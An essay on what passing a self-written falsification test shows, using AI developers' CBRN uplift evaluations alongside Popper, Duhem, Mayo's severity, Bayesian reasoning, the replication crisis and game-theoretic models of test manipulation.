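# When researchers write their own falsification tests, what does passing them show?

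## What it means to write a test of one's own claim

A falsification test is an observation or experiment that could show a claim to be wrong. Scientists test their theories this way, and AI developers now do the same with claims about how safe their models are. Very often, the person or organisation making the claim (the claimant) also chooses the pass/fail condition, meaning the result that would count for or against the claim, including the measure and the cut-off. This is a self-written test. Writing one isn't improper, and sometimes nobody else knows the subject well enough to do it. But the claimant's choices influence the result before any data exist, and a reader told only that the claim passed can't tell how much.

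### Amazon's biology test

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon staff and specialists from the firm Nemesys Insights tested an Amazon model before its release. They wanted to know whether it would help non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They ran an uplift study, an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without an AI model's help.

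For the biological part, they recruited people who had taken at least one college course in microbiology or a related life science but had not finished a major or minor in the field. One group wrote an attack plan with the model. A second group used only ordinary internet search, and a third wrote a plan using search on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Specialists scored each stage of the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing which plans had involved the model.

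The team's rule was to declare "material uplift" only if some score rose by at least 10% of its scale and the rise stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Both conditions had to hold when people who started out with the model were compared with people who had none, and again when people who revised a plan with the model were compared with their own earlier draft. The biology results did not meet this rule, so the claim that the model gives novices no material help with biological weapons passed the test.

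In the same study, reviewers rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as expert-level or better, which exceeded the team's own cut-off of 10%. This didn't change the verdict, because the team counted uplift overall only when a model exceeded every capability criterion. None of this suggests bad faith, since Amazon published the 19% and also reported that the model failed the radiological part. The result doesn't carry over to other models. Anthropic judged that its 2026 model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

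### Saying in advance what would prove one wrong

The idea that a claim earns credit by surviving an attempt to refute it comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, traces it to Vienna in 1919 and a conversation with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper described a child who did not seem to fit the theory. Adler had never seen the child, but he explained the case at once and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to think that no behaviour could count against Adler's theory. Under the theory, a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one both feel inferior and need to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue.

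Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun's edge should look slightly displaced. Arthur Eddington's expedition took photographs during the 1919 eclipse that could check this. If they had shown no displacement, as physicists before Einstein would have expected, the theory would have been wrong.

Popper drew two conclusions that people often confuse. The first, falsifiability, is that a theory counts as scientific only if some conceivable observation could refute it. The second is that a confirmation should count as evidence only when it results from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail if we did not already hold the theory. Amazon's claim easily meets the first standard, since the rule specifies which scores would have refuted it. Whether it meets the second is harder to judge, because the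 risk depends on where the team set its thresholds and how well the study could detect real help. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe when it would probably have refuted the claim if the claim were false, and in *Severe Testing* treats severity as a minimum requirement of evidence.

In *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), Imre Lakatos wrote that Popper's code of honesty requires people to specify precisely "the conditions under which one is willing to give up one's position". He added that committed Marxists and Freudians refuse to name any such conditions. Researchers can meet this requirement by writing their own tests, but the requirement doesn't limit how unlikely the conditions may be. A developer would technically meet it by promising to withdraw its safety claim if novices with the model outperform professors of virology.

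### Why a failed prediction settles less than it seems to

Lakatos did not believe that an experiment could refute a theory by itself. The reason goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, and it is a point of simple logic. If a hypothesis H implied an observation O, then the absence of O would show that H is false. But H hardly ever implies O without help. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on, about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of accepted theory:

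If a claim and a set of auxiliary assumptions together imply a particular observation, and that observation does not occur, then the claim is false, at least one of the assumptions is false, or both.

When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is false. Duhem's example, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, is the theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. The version developed by Newton and his successors implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels slower. Many physicists concluded that the projectile theory was false. Duhem answered that the experiment had refuted the system of assumptions as a whole, and that physicists could have kept the projectiles and changed something else, such as the forces that water exerts on them.

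Keeping a theory and blaming another assumption for a failed prediction is sometimes right, though it can become an excuse for never admitting defeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to everything we believe, arguing that people can hold on to any statement "come what may" if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere.

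Lakatos's answer was to judge the repairs. An adjustment is progress if it predicts a new fact that is then observed (Neptune would qualify), and a sign of decay if it only explains the failure away. On this view, a theory falls only when a better one replaces it. That is not much use to someone who has to decide this month whether to release a model, though it may be reasonable for celestial mechanics, where people can wait decades.

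Amazon's test rests on the auxiliary assumptions that participants make a real effort, that graders can tell a good plan from a bad one even though nobody will carry the plans out, and that a written plan's score reflects what a person could actually do. If biology had come out above the line, Amazon could have blamed a failure of any of these assumptions, and might have been right. The pass depends on them too, because the claim predicts *no difference* between the groups, and careless participants or undiscerning graders would also produce no difference. Clumsy use of the model would have the same effect, and there is some evidence that this happens. In a study of novices working on biology problems, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that the language models often did better alone than the novices using them.

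### The decisions inside a test

For any test, someone has to decide what to measure, where to set the cut-off, what procedure to follow, when to commit to these choices, who judges the result and what happens after a failure. Researchers testing their own claim can be lenient in every one of these decisions without lying.

The choice of measure may matter most. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology questions and design problems to solve on a computer, and those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of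 those without. The two studies used many of the same models. A developer testing its own claim that these models give novices little help would therefore have reported a pass with the laboratory measure but not with the computer measure.

Both choices are defensible. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for laboratory testing because most earlier studies tested hypothetical attack scenarios or written protocols, and someone who can describe a dangerous procedure may not be able to carry it out. But hardly anybody finished the laboratory sequence, so completion rates could barely have detected any help from the models. Using a finer measure, Hong and colleagues found that people with models were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps.

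Researchers have to choose cut-offs by judgment. Amazon's team chose 10% for expert-level ratings after consulting its specialists, but another team could have defended 5% or 20%. The way a rule combines results is also a cut-off, though a less visible one. In the chemical part of the study, people who revised a plan with the model improved its operational side (roughly, the non-scientific part of an attack). The gain came close to the threshold, but the team recorded no material uplift. If two independent comparisons each have a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, a rule that requires both has a 36% chance of detecting it.

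The correction for multiple comparisons also favors a developer who hopes to find no effect. It is needed because, among many comparisons, a few will look significant by luck. With 20 comparisons, the usual correction divides the 5% standard by 20, so each must reach 0.25%. This stricter standard makes effects harder to detect, which in most of science works against the person making the claim, who hopes to find one.

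Procedure includes who takes part, how long they have and whose results are analysed. In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. The P-value was 0.059, meaning that a gap at least this large in the models' favour would turn up about 6% of the time if the models made no difference. That is not statistically significant by the conventional standard of 0.05. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a P-value of 0.025, which is significant by the same standard. Hong and colleagues reported both results, but a claimant could report only the convenient one and give a respectable reason, because there are arguments for using either group.

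Sample size is also part of the test. The trial's planners expected far more people to finish than did, and at the actual completion rates they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Timing also matters, because a claimant who settles the rule after seeing the data can choose whichever version passes, perhaps without noticing. But studies sometimes need to change course. On the second day of the laboratory trial, the researchers added an easier milestone to the pipetting task because few people were meeting the original standard and the rest would have been stuck. The change was sensible, and they disclosed it. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had access to the models, so it was hard to use the change to favour either group. The same change would be worth very little if it came from a developer who could already see which group was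 ahead.

Amazon handled the judging well. Each plan received at least four blinded ratings, and extra reviewers were added when the first ones disagreed by more than a set amount. Numerical rules also help, because a word like "meaningful" lets the judge decide afterwards what it meant, as Adler could when he judged whether a case fitted his own theory.

The last question is what happens after a failure. When the model exceeded the radiological thresholds, Amazon added training data aimed at the specific kinds of help the study had found, updated its content filters and tested again with the same framework. This time the model stayed below the thresholds. Fixing and retesting is reasonable for an engineering product, but a repair that targets what the test measured may improve the score more than it improves safety. A claimant who can always try again will also pass eventually. If a test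 catches a dangerous model four times in five, three independent attempts on the same unchanged model produce at least one pass about 49% of the time.

### The replication crisis

Together, such freedoms can make published results unreliable, as psychologists learned in the replication crisis, when researchers repeated published experiments and often failed to get the same results. In the best-known attempt, *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where it could get them. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but found in 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were on average half as large.

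A failed repeat does not prove the original wrong, because Duhem's point applies and the second experiment may have differed from the first in some way that mattered. But a drop of that size across a hundred studies is hard to explain by details of procedure. Two other explanations have attracted most of the attention, and neither requires fraud. One is flexible analysis. A researcher who tries five independent analyses of pure noise has a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level, and with twenty the chance is 64%. The other is selective publication, where journals print the successes and the failures go unpublished.

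*Evaluate what is claimed to be confirmed* (2025) proposes an 11-item form for finding this kind of leeway in a study, from the wording of the hypothesis to the analysis. Such a form can expose the leeway but can't remove it. Most of the remedies researchers have tried involve giving some of the decisions to somebody else, or at least committing to them early.

In preregistration, researchers post a time-stamped public record of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they see the data. With a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the question and methods and accepts the article before the results exist. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who hold opposed views and predict different results design a study together. In red-team review, people are recruited to find faults in a study's design or analysis. (In AI model red teaming, by contrast, people try to make a model behave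 harmfully to find out whether it can.) In an independent replication, other researchers run the study again and collect new data. An assigned auditor is an inspector chosen by someone other than the inspected organisation. In AI, an independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests the developer's models or checks its safety claims, though the developer may well have set the cut-off for the test.

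## How much passing a test should change belief

Passing a test is evidence for a claim only if the claim would have been less likely to pass had it been false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, shows how much a pass is worth. In its odds form the rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The odds after a pass are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a pass if the claim is true divided by the probability of a pass if it is false. Passing an expensive test with eminent specialists should therefore raise the odds more than passing a cheap one only if the money and the specialists increase this ratio.

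### A lenient test and a strict test

Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and compare two tests that a true claim would pass equally often.

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a true claim passes | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that a false claim passes | 80% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.19 | 19 |
| Probability of the claim after a pass | 54% | 95% |
| Probability of the claim after a failure | 20% | 5% |

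Someone who hears only that the claim passed doesn't know which column applies. Failing the lenient test would be evidence against the claim, but passing it can't raise belief in the claim much, because a pass was likely all along (87.5%, averaging over true and false). If a claimant designs a test that is nearly certain to be passed, a pass can't be strong evidence to anyone who knows how the test works.

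The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose a developer claims that its models make no difference, and the only alternative is that they double the odds. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the claim would pass such a trial about 95% of the time if true and 64% of the time if false. A pass is therefore about 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, which would raise a 50% belief in the claim to about 60%.

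### Choosing one condition out of ten

Suppose the claimant tries ten independent pass/fail conditions, each as strict as the strict test, and reports one that the claim passed. A false claim fails all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it passes at least one about 40% of the time. A true claim almost certainly passes at least one. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore about 1/0.40, or 2.5, instead of 19. The probability of the claim rises from 50% to about 71%, instead of 95%.

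The reported condition looks the same as it would if the claimant had never considered another. Ten versions of a test are easy to reach, since two measures, two cut-offs and three ways of handling people who drop out make twelve. Real versions overlap because they use the same participants, which makes the loss smaller than in this example. If the claimant published all ten results and only one was a pass, then by the same arithmetic the results would count heavily against the claim, because a true claim should have passed nine or ten.

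### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo measures a test's severity as the probability that a claim would not have passed so well if it were false. The strict test has a severity of 95%, the lenient test 20%, and the search through ten conditions about 60%.

Severity depends on the exact claim as well as on the test. Mayo's example is a plant whose cooling system should keep discharged water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Inspectors take 100 measurements and get an average of 152, with a standard error of 1 degree (roughly, how far such an average typically falls from the true temperature). If the water were at 150 or below, about 98% or more of such samples would have given a lower average, so the claim that it is above 150 passes with a severity of about 98%. The severity is 84% for the claim that the water is above 151, but only 16% for the claim that it is above 153, because water at 153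 would usually have given an average higher than 152.

The same reasoning applies when a study finds no difference. Mayo asks how probable a larger difference than the one observed would have been if the true effect were of some stated size. If a larger difference would have been very probable, the data are good evidence that the effect is smaller than that size. Amazon's biology result would therefore support "the model adds less than 30% of the scale" better than "the model adds less than 10%".

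None of this gives the probability that a claim is true. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo treats being probable and being well tested as different goals, since a probable claim may be "terribly tested" by the data offered for it. Someone deciding whether to rely on a claim will usually want to know both how probable it is and how well it has been tested.

Roberts, in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, objects that no broad theory can meet Mayo's requirement, because the test must be likely to expose the theory whichever way it is false. Newton's theory of gravitation passed many tests in the solar system, but it would have passed them even if Einstein's theory were true, because the instruments then in use couldn't detect the difference between the two theories' predictions. By Mayo's definition those tests weren't severe, even though nobody had yet thought of Einstein's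 theory. Mayo answers that scientists test a theory piece by piece, through narrow claims about particular errors. Roberts replies that even these claims often rest on assumptions that the experiment didn't check.

I think the objection matters a good deal for safety claims.

 

A study can severely test whether novices gain less than 10% on a particular score, but "this model is safe" can be false in ways that no single study would detect. The likelihood ratio is also hard to estimate, because the chance that a false claim passes is an average over all the ways it could be false, weighted by someone's judgment of how plausible each one is.

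### Popper's measure and the demand for sincerity

Popper also wanted a measure of severity. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, gives it as:

severity = p(e, hb) / p(e, b)

Here e is the evidence, h is the hypothesis and b is background knowledge, including the auxiliary assumptions accepted for the test. The numerator is the probability of the evidence given both the hypothesis and the background knowledge, and the denominator is its probability given the background knowledge alone. The measure is high when the hypothesis predicts something that would otherwise be surprising.

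If a claim starts at 50%, the lenient test scores 0.95/0.875, or about 1.09, and the strict test scores 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. To a Bayesian, these scores are the factors by which a pass multiplies the claim's probability, so passing the lenient test raises it from 50% to about 54%, and passing the strict test raises it to 95%. Popper would have rejected this reading because he denied that evidence can make a theory probable. The Bayesian reading also limits the score to 1 divided by the starting probability, so a test of a claim already held at 90% can't score above about 1.11. Mayo's severity has no such limit because it doesn't depend on prior belief.

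Popper added that evidence counts only if it comes from "genuine or sincere attempts to refute" the hypothesis. Rubin explains that this rule concerned the test, not the researcher's state of mind. Given background knowledge alone, the predicted result should have a probability well below one half. The test should also set the hypothesis against a serious, accepted rival that predicts something different, as the 1919 eclipse observations did. Popper conceded that nobody could fully formalise the requirement.

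Mayo and Popper disagree about the claimant who quietly tried ten conditions. Popper's measure depends only on the evidence, the hypothesis and the background knowledge as the researcher finally states them, so it is the same whether the condition was the only one tried or the best of ten. Mayo counts the search as part of the test, so the severity falls from 95% to 60%. She adds that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough. Popper knew that scientists favour their own theories, but thought that this "need not create a great obstacle to science", because colleagues or the next generation would be eager to refute those theories. Rubin uses the disagreement between Mayo and Popper to question a common argument for preregistration.

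Leaving bias to the critics works when they can see what the researcher did. They can object to a lenient cut-off in a published report, but they can't correct for nine failed conditions that the report left out. Criticism also takes time, and a developer may release a model before critics respond.

### Whether Bayes factors can capture severity

A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio that compares two stated statistical hypotheses. By a common convention, a factor between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence and one between 10 and 30 is strong. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) argues that Bayesians can account for severity when they plan a study by choosing hypotheses that make specific and sharply different predictions.

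They imagine a trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, with 20 patients on each. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of treatment A below 50% and that of treatment B above 50%. A specific hypothesis puts A between 20% and 30% and B between 70% and 80%. Each hypothesis is compared with a model in which every pair of success rates is equally likely. If A then helps 5 patients and B helps 15, the Bayes factor is 3.9 for the vague hypothesis and 16.5 for the specific one. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of the possible pairs of rates, so its Bayes factor can never exceed 4, however many patients take part. The specific hypothesis covers 1% of them, so its Bayes factor could reach 100. Wording a claim loosely therefore limits how much passing a test can support it.

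Van Dongen and colleagues also calculate how often a planned study would mislead. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, 9.6% of studies with 36 people in each group would produce at least moderate evidence that there is no effect, compared with 0.2% of studies with 190 people in each group. These figures are useful to anyone who claims that a model gives no help.

They accept, however, that the severity of the test does not change the Bayes factor once the data are collected. Mayo replied in 2025 that severity then plays no part in judging the evidence. One of Mayo's examples is a drug trial that finds no overall benefit. The researcher searches through subgroups of patients and different measures of health until some group does better on the drug. The Bayes factor for a benefit in that group may be large, even if such a search would probably have found an apparent benefit in a trial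 of a useless drug. Mayo compares this to a marksman who shoots at a wall and then draws the target around a cluster of holes. In another example, a researcher keeps adding data and stops as soon as the result is statistically significant. With no limit on the amount of data, the researcher is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no effect.

Mayo also objects that the two hypotheses may leave out most of the possibilities. Seeing one white swan counts infinitely in favour of "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but does very little to rule out that only 30% are white.

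A Bayesian can answer the subgroup example by giving a hypothesis that came out of such a search a low starting probability. Mayo thinks the fault lies instead in the test's inability to find errors, which would remain even if the hypothesis were believable. Van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's severity does not account for what is normal. If the plant's water were normally at 100 degrees, a reading of 152 would plainly call for emergency action, yet the severity of the claim that it is above 153 degrees would still be 16%. Mayo answers that a reading 50 standard errors above normal should make people suspect the thermometer, and that almost any exaggerated claim looks good compared with a bad enough rival.

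For self-written tests, much of this disagreement goes away once the evidence includes how the report came about. The 2.5 in the ten-conditions example is itself a likelihood ratio, based on how often a false claim would have led to a *report* of a pass. A Bayes factor calculated from the reported condition alone would be 19. Mayo is right to criticize the second calculation, but a careful Bayesian doesn't need to defend it. The two sides still disagree about cases where researchers disclose everything, such as openly adding participants until the result is clear, but readers of a developer's safety report seldom have full disclosure.

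### Predicting a result and fitting a theory to it

Philosophers have long argued over whether a result supports a theory more if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". The economist John Maynard Keynes later argued that proposing a theory before seeing the data adds no support in itself. He thought that people who do so usually have some other reason for the theory, and that this reason gives it the extra support.

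Data can support a theory that was built to fit them. Mayo's example is a teacher who calculates a class's average test score from the students' scores. The claim about the average comes entirely from the data, and it could hardly be wrong.

Patrick Maher makes a better case for prediction with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory and have the same data, but almost anyone would trust the forecaster more about the last toss. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the forecaster very probably has a reliable method, and the successful prediction matters here as evidence of that. In Marc Lange's version, the tosses strictly alternate between tails and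 heads, and the forecaster's advantage nearly disappears because anyone can see the pattern.

John Worrall thinks the support that data give a theory depends on whether researchers needed the data to construct it. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands in an experiment. Those bands can't then support the wave theory itself, because the physicists used them to calculate the wavelength. But a different experiment can support the theory if its result matches what the theory predicts for that wavelength. Data known before a theory was proposed may also be strong evidence for it. Astronomers had long known that planets sometimes appear to move backwards. This follows naturally from Copernicus's view that the Earth is a moving planet, whereas Ptolemy's system needed extra circles to produce it. In *Prediction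 and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that the order of theory and evidence matters and argues that Maher's account is a less well formulated version of his own.

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue that fitting a theory to data is risky because measurements contain random error. A theory that fits the data too closely also fits the error, which makes it worse at predicting new data. They suggest that the method is defective only when researchers fail to guard against this.

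A cut-off that a claimant chooses after seeing the scores is like the wavelength in Worrall's example. The claimant has used the data to set the cut-off, so the same data can't also test whether the claim meets it. A cut-off from earlier research would not have this problem, even if the claimant applied it to old data.

Making a prediction first may also have a disadvantage. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) observes that scientists who have made a prediction have a motive to alter the data to match it, consciously or not, while scientists who have yet to form a theory can fit one to whatever they find. Dellsén cites an analysis of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data. Dellsén thinks that prediction may have advantages too, and that there is often no obvious way to tell whether they outweigh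 those of accommodation. The argument applies less well to a developer that wants to release a model, because the developer has a motive to favour one conclusion whether or not it wrote down a prediction. But the argument does show that committing to a condition early only guards against changing the condition later, and that somebody still has to collect and score the data honestly.

### Why it matters who wrote the test

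The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule compares the chance of a pass if the hypothesis is true with the chance if it is false. If a rival had written and run the same test with the same chances of a pass, the ratio would be the same. But readers seldom know those chances, and knowing who wrote the test helps in estimating them.

Suppose a reader sees a pass on the strict test and thinks there is one chance in ten that the claimant tried ten conditions and picked this one. A false claim would then produce such a report with probability 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 8.5%, and a true claim would produce one with probability of about 95.5%. The ratio falls from 19 to about 11, and the claim's probability reaches 92% instead of 95%, a discount that is reasonable even if no one cheated. If the reader thinks the chance of such a search is one in two, the ratio is about 4.3 and the claim's probability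 reaches 81%.

A claimant may also write a harder test than an outsider would, because they may know the claim's weak points better than any outsider, though a claimant who wants to pass has a reason to write an easier one. Who wrote the test matters less the more a reader can check directly. A dated record can show that there was only one condition, and running the test on a model already known to help novices can show whether it catches false claims. If those checks confirm that a false claim would pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19 again, even if the claimant wrote the whole test.

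## What follows when the test's author wants it passed

Economists model testing as a game between a claimant who wants to pass and a checker who wants the truth. The claimant chooses what to assert or how to test it, and the checker, who may be a regulator, an editor or a reader, chooses what to reward or believe. Each takes the other's aims into account. The models are very simple, but they show what a rule achieves when people respond to it strategically.

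### Naming an impossible colour

Popper wanted theories that evidence could refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, asked whether this demand keeps out people who know nothing. Their simplest case is an urn with balls of n possible colours. An expert claims to have looked inside, and a checker can't tell whether this is true. No draw can refute the claim that every colour is possible, so the checker requires the expert to declare at least one colour impossible. The expert receives a payment u for doing so. The checker then draws one ball, and the expert pays a penalty d if its colour was declared impossible.

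Suppose there are ten colours, the payment is 100 and the penalty is 900. An ignorant expert who names red would lose 800 if every ball were red, so an expert who judges each gamble by its worst case would refuse. But the expert can pick the colour at random, giving each the same chance. Whatever the urn holds, the ball then matches the named colour with probability 1/10. The expected payoff is 100 − 900/10 = 10, so even an expert this pessimistic would accept.

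A larger penalty doesn't help, because the checker also wants real experts to take part. An expert who has seen equal numbers of all ten colours must still name one to rule out, and faces the same 1/10 risk as the guesser. If the penalty rises above 1,000, both refuse to take part. Asking the expert to rule out j of n colours changes the risk to j/n for both, and the payment has to rise to match.

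The result is about who will take the test, not what a pass shows. Someone who rules out nine of the ten colours at random survives only 10% of the time, so survival would be good evidence of knowledge. Ruling out just one colour is also a falsifiable claim, but someone who does so at random survives 90% of the time, so a pass gives a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1.

### The general theorem

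Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant expert can expect to gain even when the checker has unlimited data. In their general model, the expert announces a theory that gives the probability of each next outcome after any possible record of past ones. The theory counts as falsifiable if, after every finite record, it rules out some finite continuation. The expert knows nothing about the process and judges every plan by the worst data that could arrive. The checker can collect data forever and can make the penalty as large and the reward as small as they like. Even so, the expert can choose a falsifiable theory at random in a way that gives a positive expected payoff whatever the data turn out to be. The assumptions about the expert and the checker are unrealistic, but they make the expert's task harder, so the result also holds under milder ones.

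With coin tosses, for example, the expert can divide the future into blocks of 10 tosses, then 11, then 12 and so on, pick one sequence at random for each block and declare it impossible. There is always another block to come, so the theory always remains falsifiable. But the chance of a refutation is 1/2¹⁰ in the first block and 1/2¹¹ in the second, and the total chance over all the blocks is at most 1/512, about 0.2%. If the penalty makes even that risk too high, the expert can lower it by starting with longer blocks.

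Olszewski and Sandroni then looked at other contracts. In a verification contract, the expert may pay something at the start and later receives money if the data fit the theory. In a refutation contract, the expert may receive money at the start and later pays if the data do not fit. They proved that no verification contract can attract informed experts while keeping out ignorant ones, provided that payments in the distant future are small. If learning about the subject costs anything, experts under such a contract prefer to stay ignorant. Some refutation contracts do attract informed experts and keep out ignorant ones, but the one based on Popper's criterion does not.

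Their example uses Popper's swans. One swan appears in each period, and the checker watches for a long run of white swans followed by one of another colour. Any theory must give this event a smaller and smaller probability as the required run gets longer. The checker therefore chooses a run long enough that the expert's theory gives the event a probability of at most 1%, pays the expert 0.02, and charges 1 if the event happens. An expert who knows the true probabilities expects to gain at least 0.01. An ignorant expert can choose a theory at random, but for any method of doing so, some run is long enough to count against nearly all the theories it might produce. If the first non-white swan appears after a run of that length, the expert almost certainly has to pay, so a pessimistic ignorant expert refuses the contract.

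The contract works against ignorant experts only on this peculiar kind of record, as Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge, and a less pessimistic one might accept it. The contract also requires unlimited data. Their companion paper, *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), shows that an ignorant expert can delay rejection for any fixed number of periods, under any test that a true theory would probably pass. Since every actual study ends, refutation's advantage over verification is of little use to someone checking a single study.

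The companion paper also suggests a more practical remedy, which is to restrict the theories an expert may propose. Suppose there are only two candidates, they predict clearly different data, and the test passes the true one at least 95% of the time. No matter how the guesser randomises, one of the two theories has at most an even chance of being chosen. If that theory is true, the guesser passes at most 52.5% of the time. The 1919 eclipse observations were a test of this sort.

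Choosing a test at random and keeping the choice secret gives no protection if the expert knows how likely the checker is to use each test. The checker has to choose in a way the expert doesn't expect.

### Experts who can find out more

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, argue that Popper's criterion works after all if informed experts can learn more before committing. In their example, the world has two possible states, and an expert is paid 250 for naming one as impossible but fined 600 if wrong. Someone who guesses is wrong half the time in the worst case, so they expect to lose 50 (250 − 300) and refuse.

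An informed expert who gives one of the states a probability of at most one third can name that state and expect to gain at least 50. An informed expert who thinks the two states about equally likely would do no better than the guesser without more evidence, but can pay 50 for an experiment that points to the true state three times out of four. That expert then expects to gain 250 − 150 − 50 = 50. All the informed experts therefore accept, and the guesser declines.

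In the urn example, the checker had to offer terms acceptable to an expert whose knowledge didn't help them name a colour, and a guesser would accept those terms too. Whitmeyer and Zhang remove this problem by letting that expert learn something useful. This seems closer to research, where people who understand a subject can often run another experiment first.

However, their guesser can't learn and expects the worst. Whitmeyer and Zhang concede that the result fails if ignorant experts have opinions about the odds and the checker doesn't know what they are. No contract can then attract every informed expert and repel every ignorant one, because an ignorant but confident expert will accept the same terms as an informed one. If informed experts can learn enough, the checker can still exclude ignorant experts who hold all but a tiny share of the possible opinions. How much this helps depends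 on how many ignorant experts hold the remaining opinions, which the model doesn't specify.

### What the checker asks to see

What a pass shows also depends on how much of a theory the checker asks to see. A common check on a forecaster who gives the probability of rain each morning is calibration, which means that it should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning will pass without knowing any meteorology. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises in the right way can pass a calibration test whatever the weather.

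In *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni found that many other tests have the same weakness. Ignorant forecasters can't pass some tests, but those tests have to use predictions that depend on data nobody has yet observed when the checker rejects the forecasts. For example, the checker would need to know what the forecaster would predict for Thursday if Wednesday turned out wet or dry. A checker who collects only each morning's forecast for that day can't run such a test.

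The theorem is about long series of forecasts, so it applies to a single experiment only by analogy. Still, it gives a checker some reason to ask for the whole theory, including its predictions for experiments nobody plans to run, rather than just the one prediction the claimant has offered to test.

### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) differs from all these models in letting the claimant, rather than the checker, design the test. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order) and must report the full outcome honestly.

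Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. Among 100 defendants, the results would on average be:

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
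| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the defendants with an incriminating result are guilty, so that result raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 50%. That is just enough to convict if the judge resolves ties in the prosecutor's favour. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. This happens even though nobody lies or hides anything, and the judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

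Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. The judge learns something, since a result that clears the defendant proves innocence, but decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

The judge can change this by being harder to convince. If the judge convicted only when at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation would incriminate just 1 in 21 innocent defendants. The judge would convict about 33 of the 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. Similarly, a reader who has no say in how a developer tests its model can have some influence by being harder to convince, if the developer needs to convince that reader.

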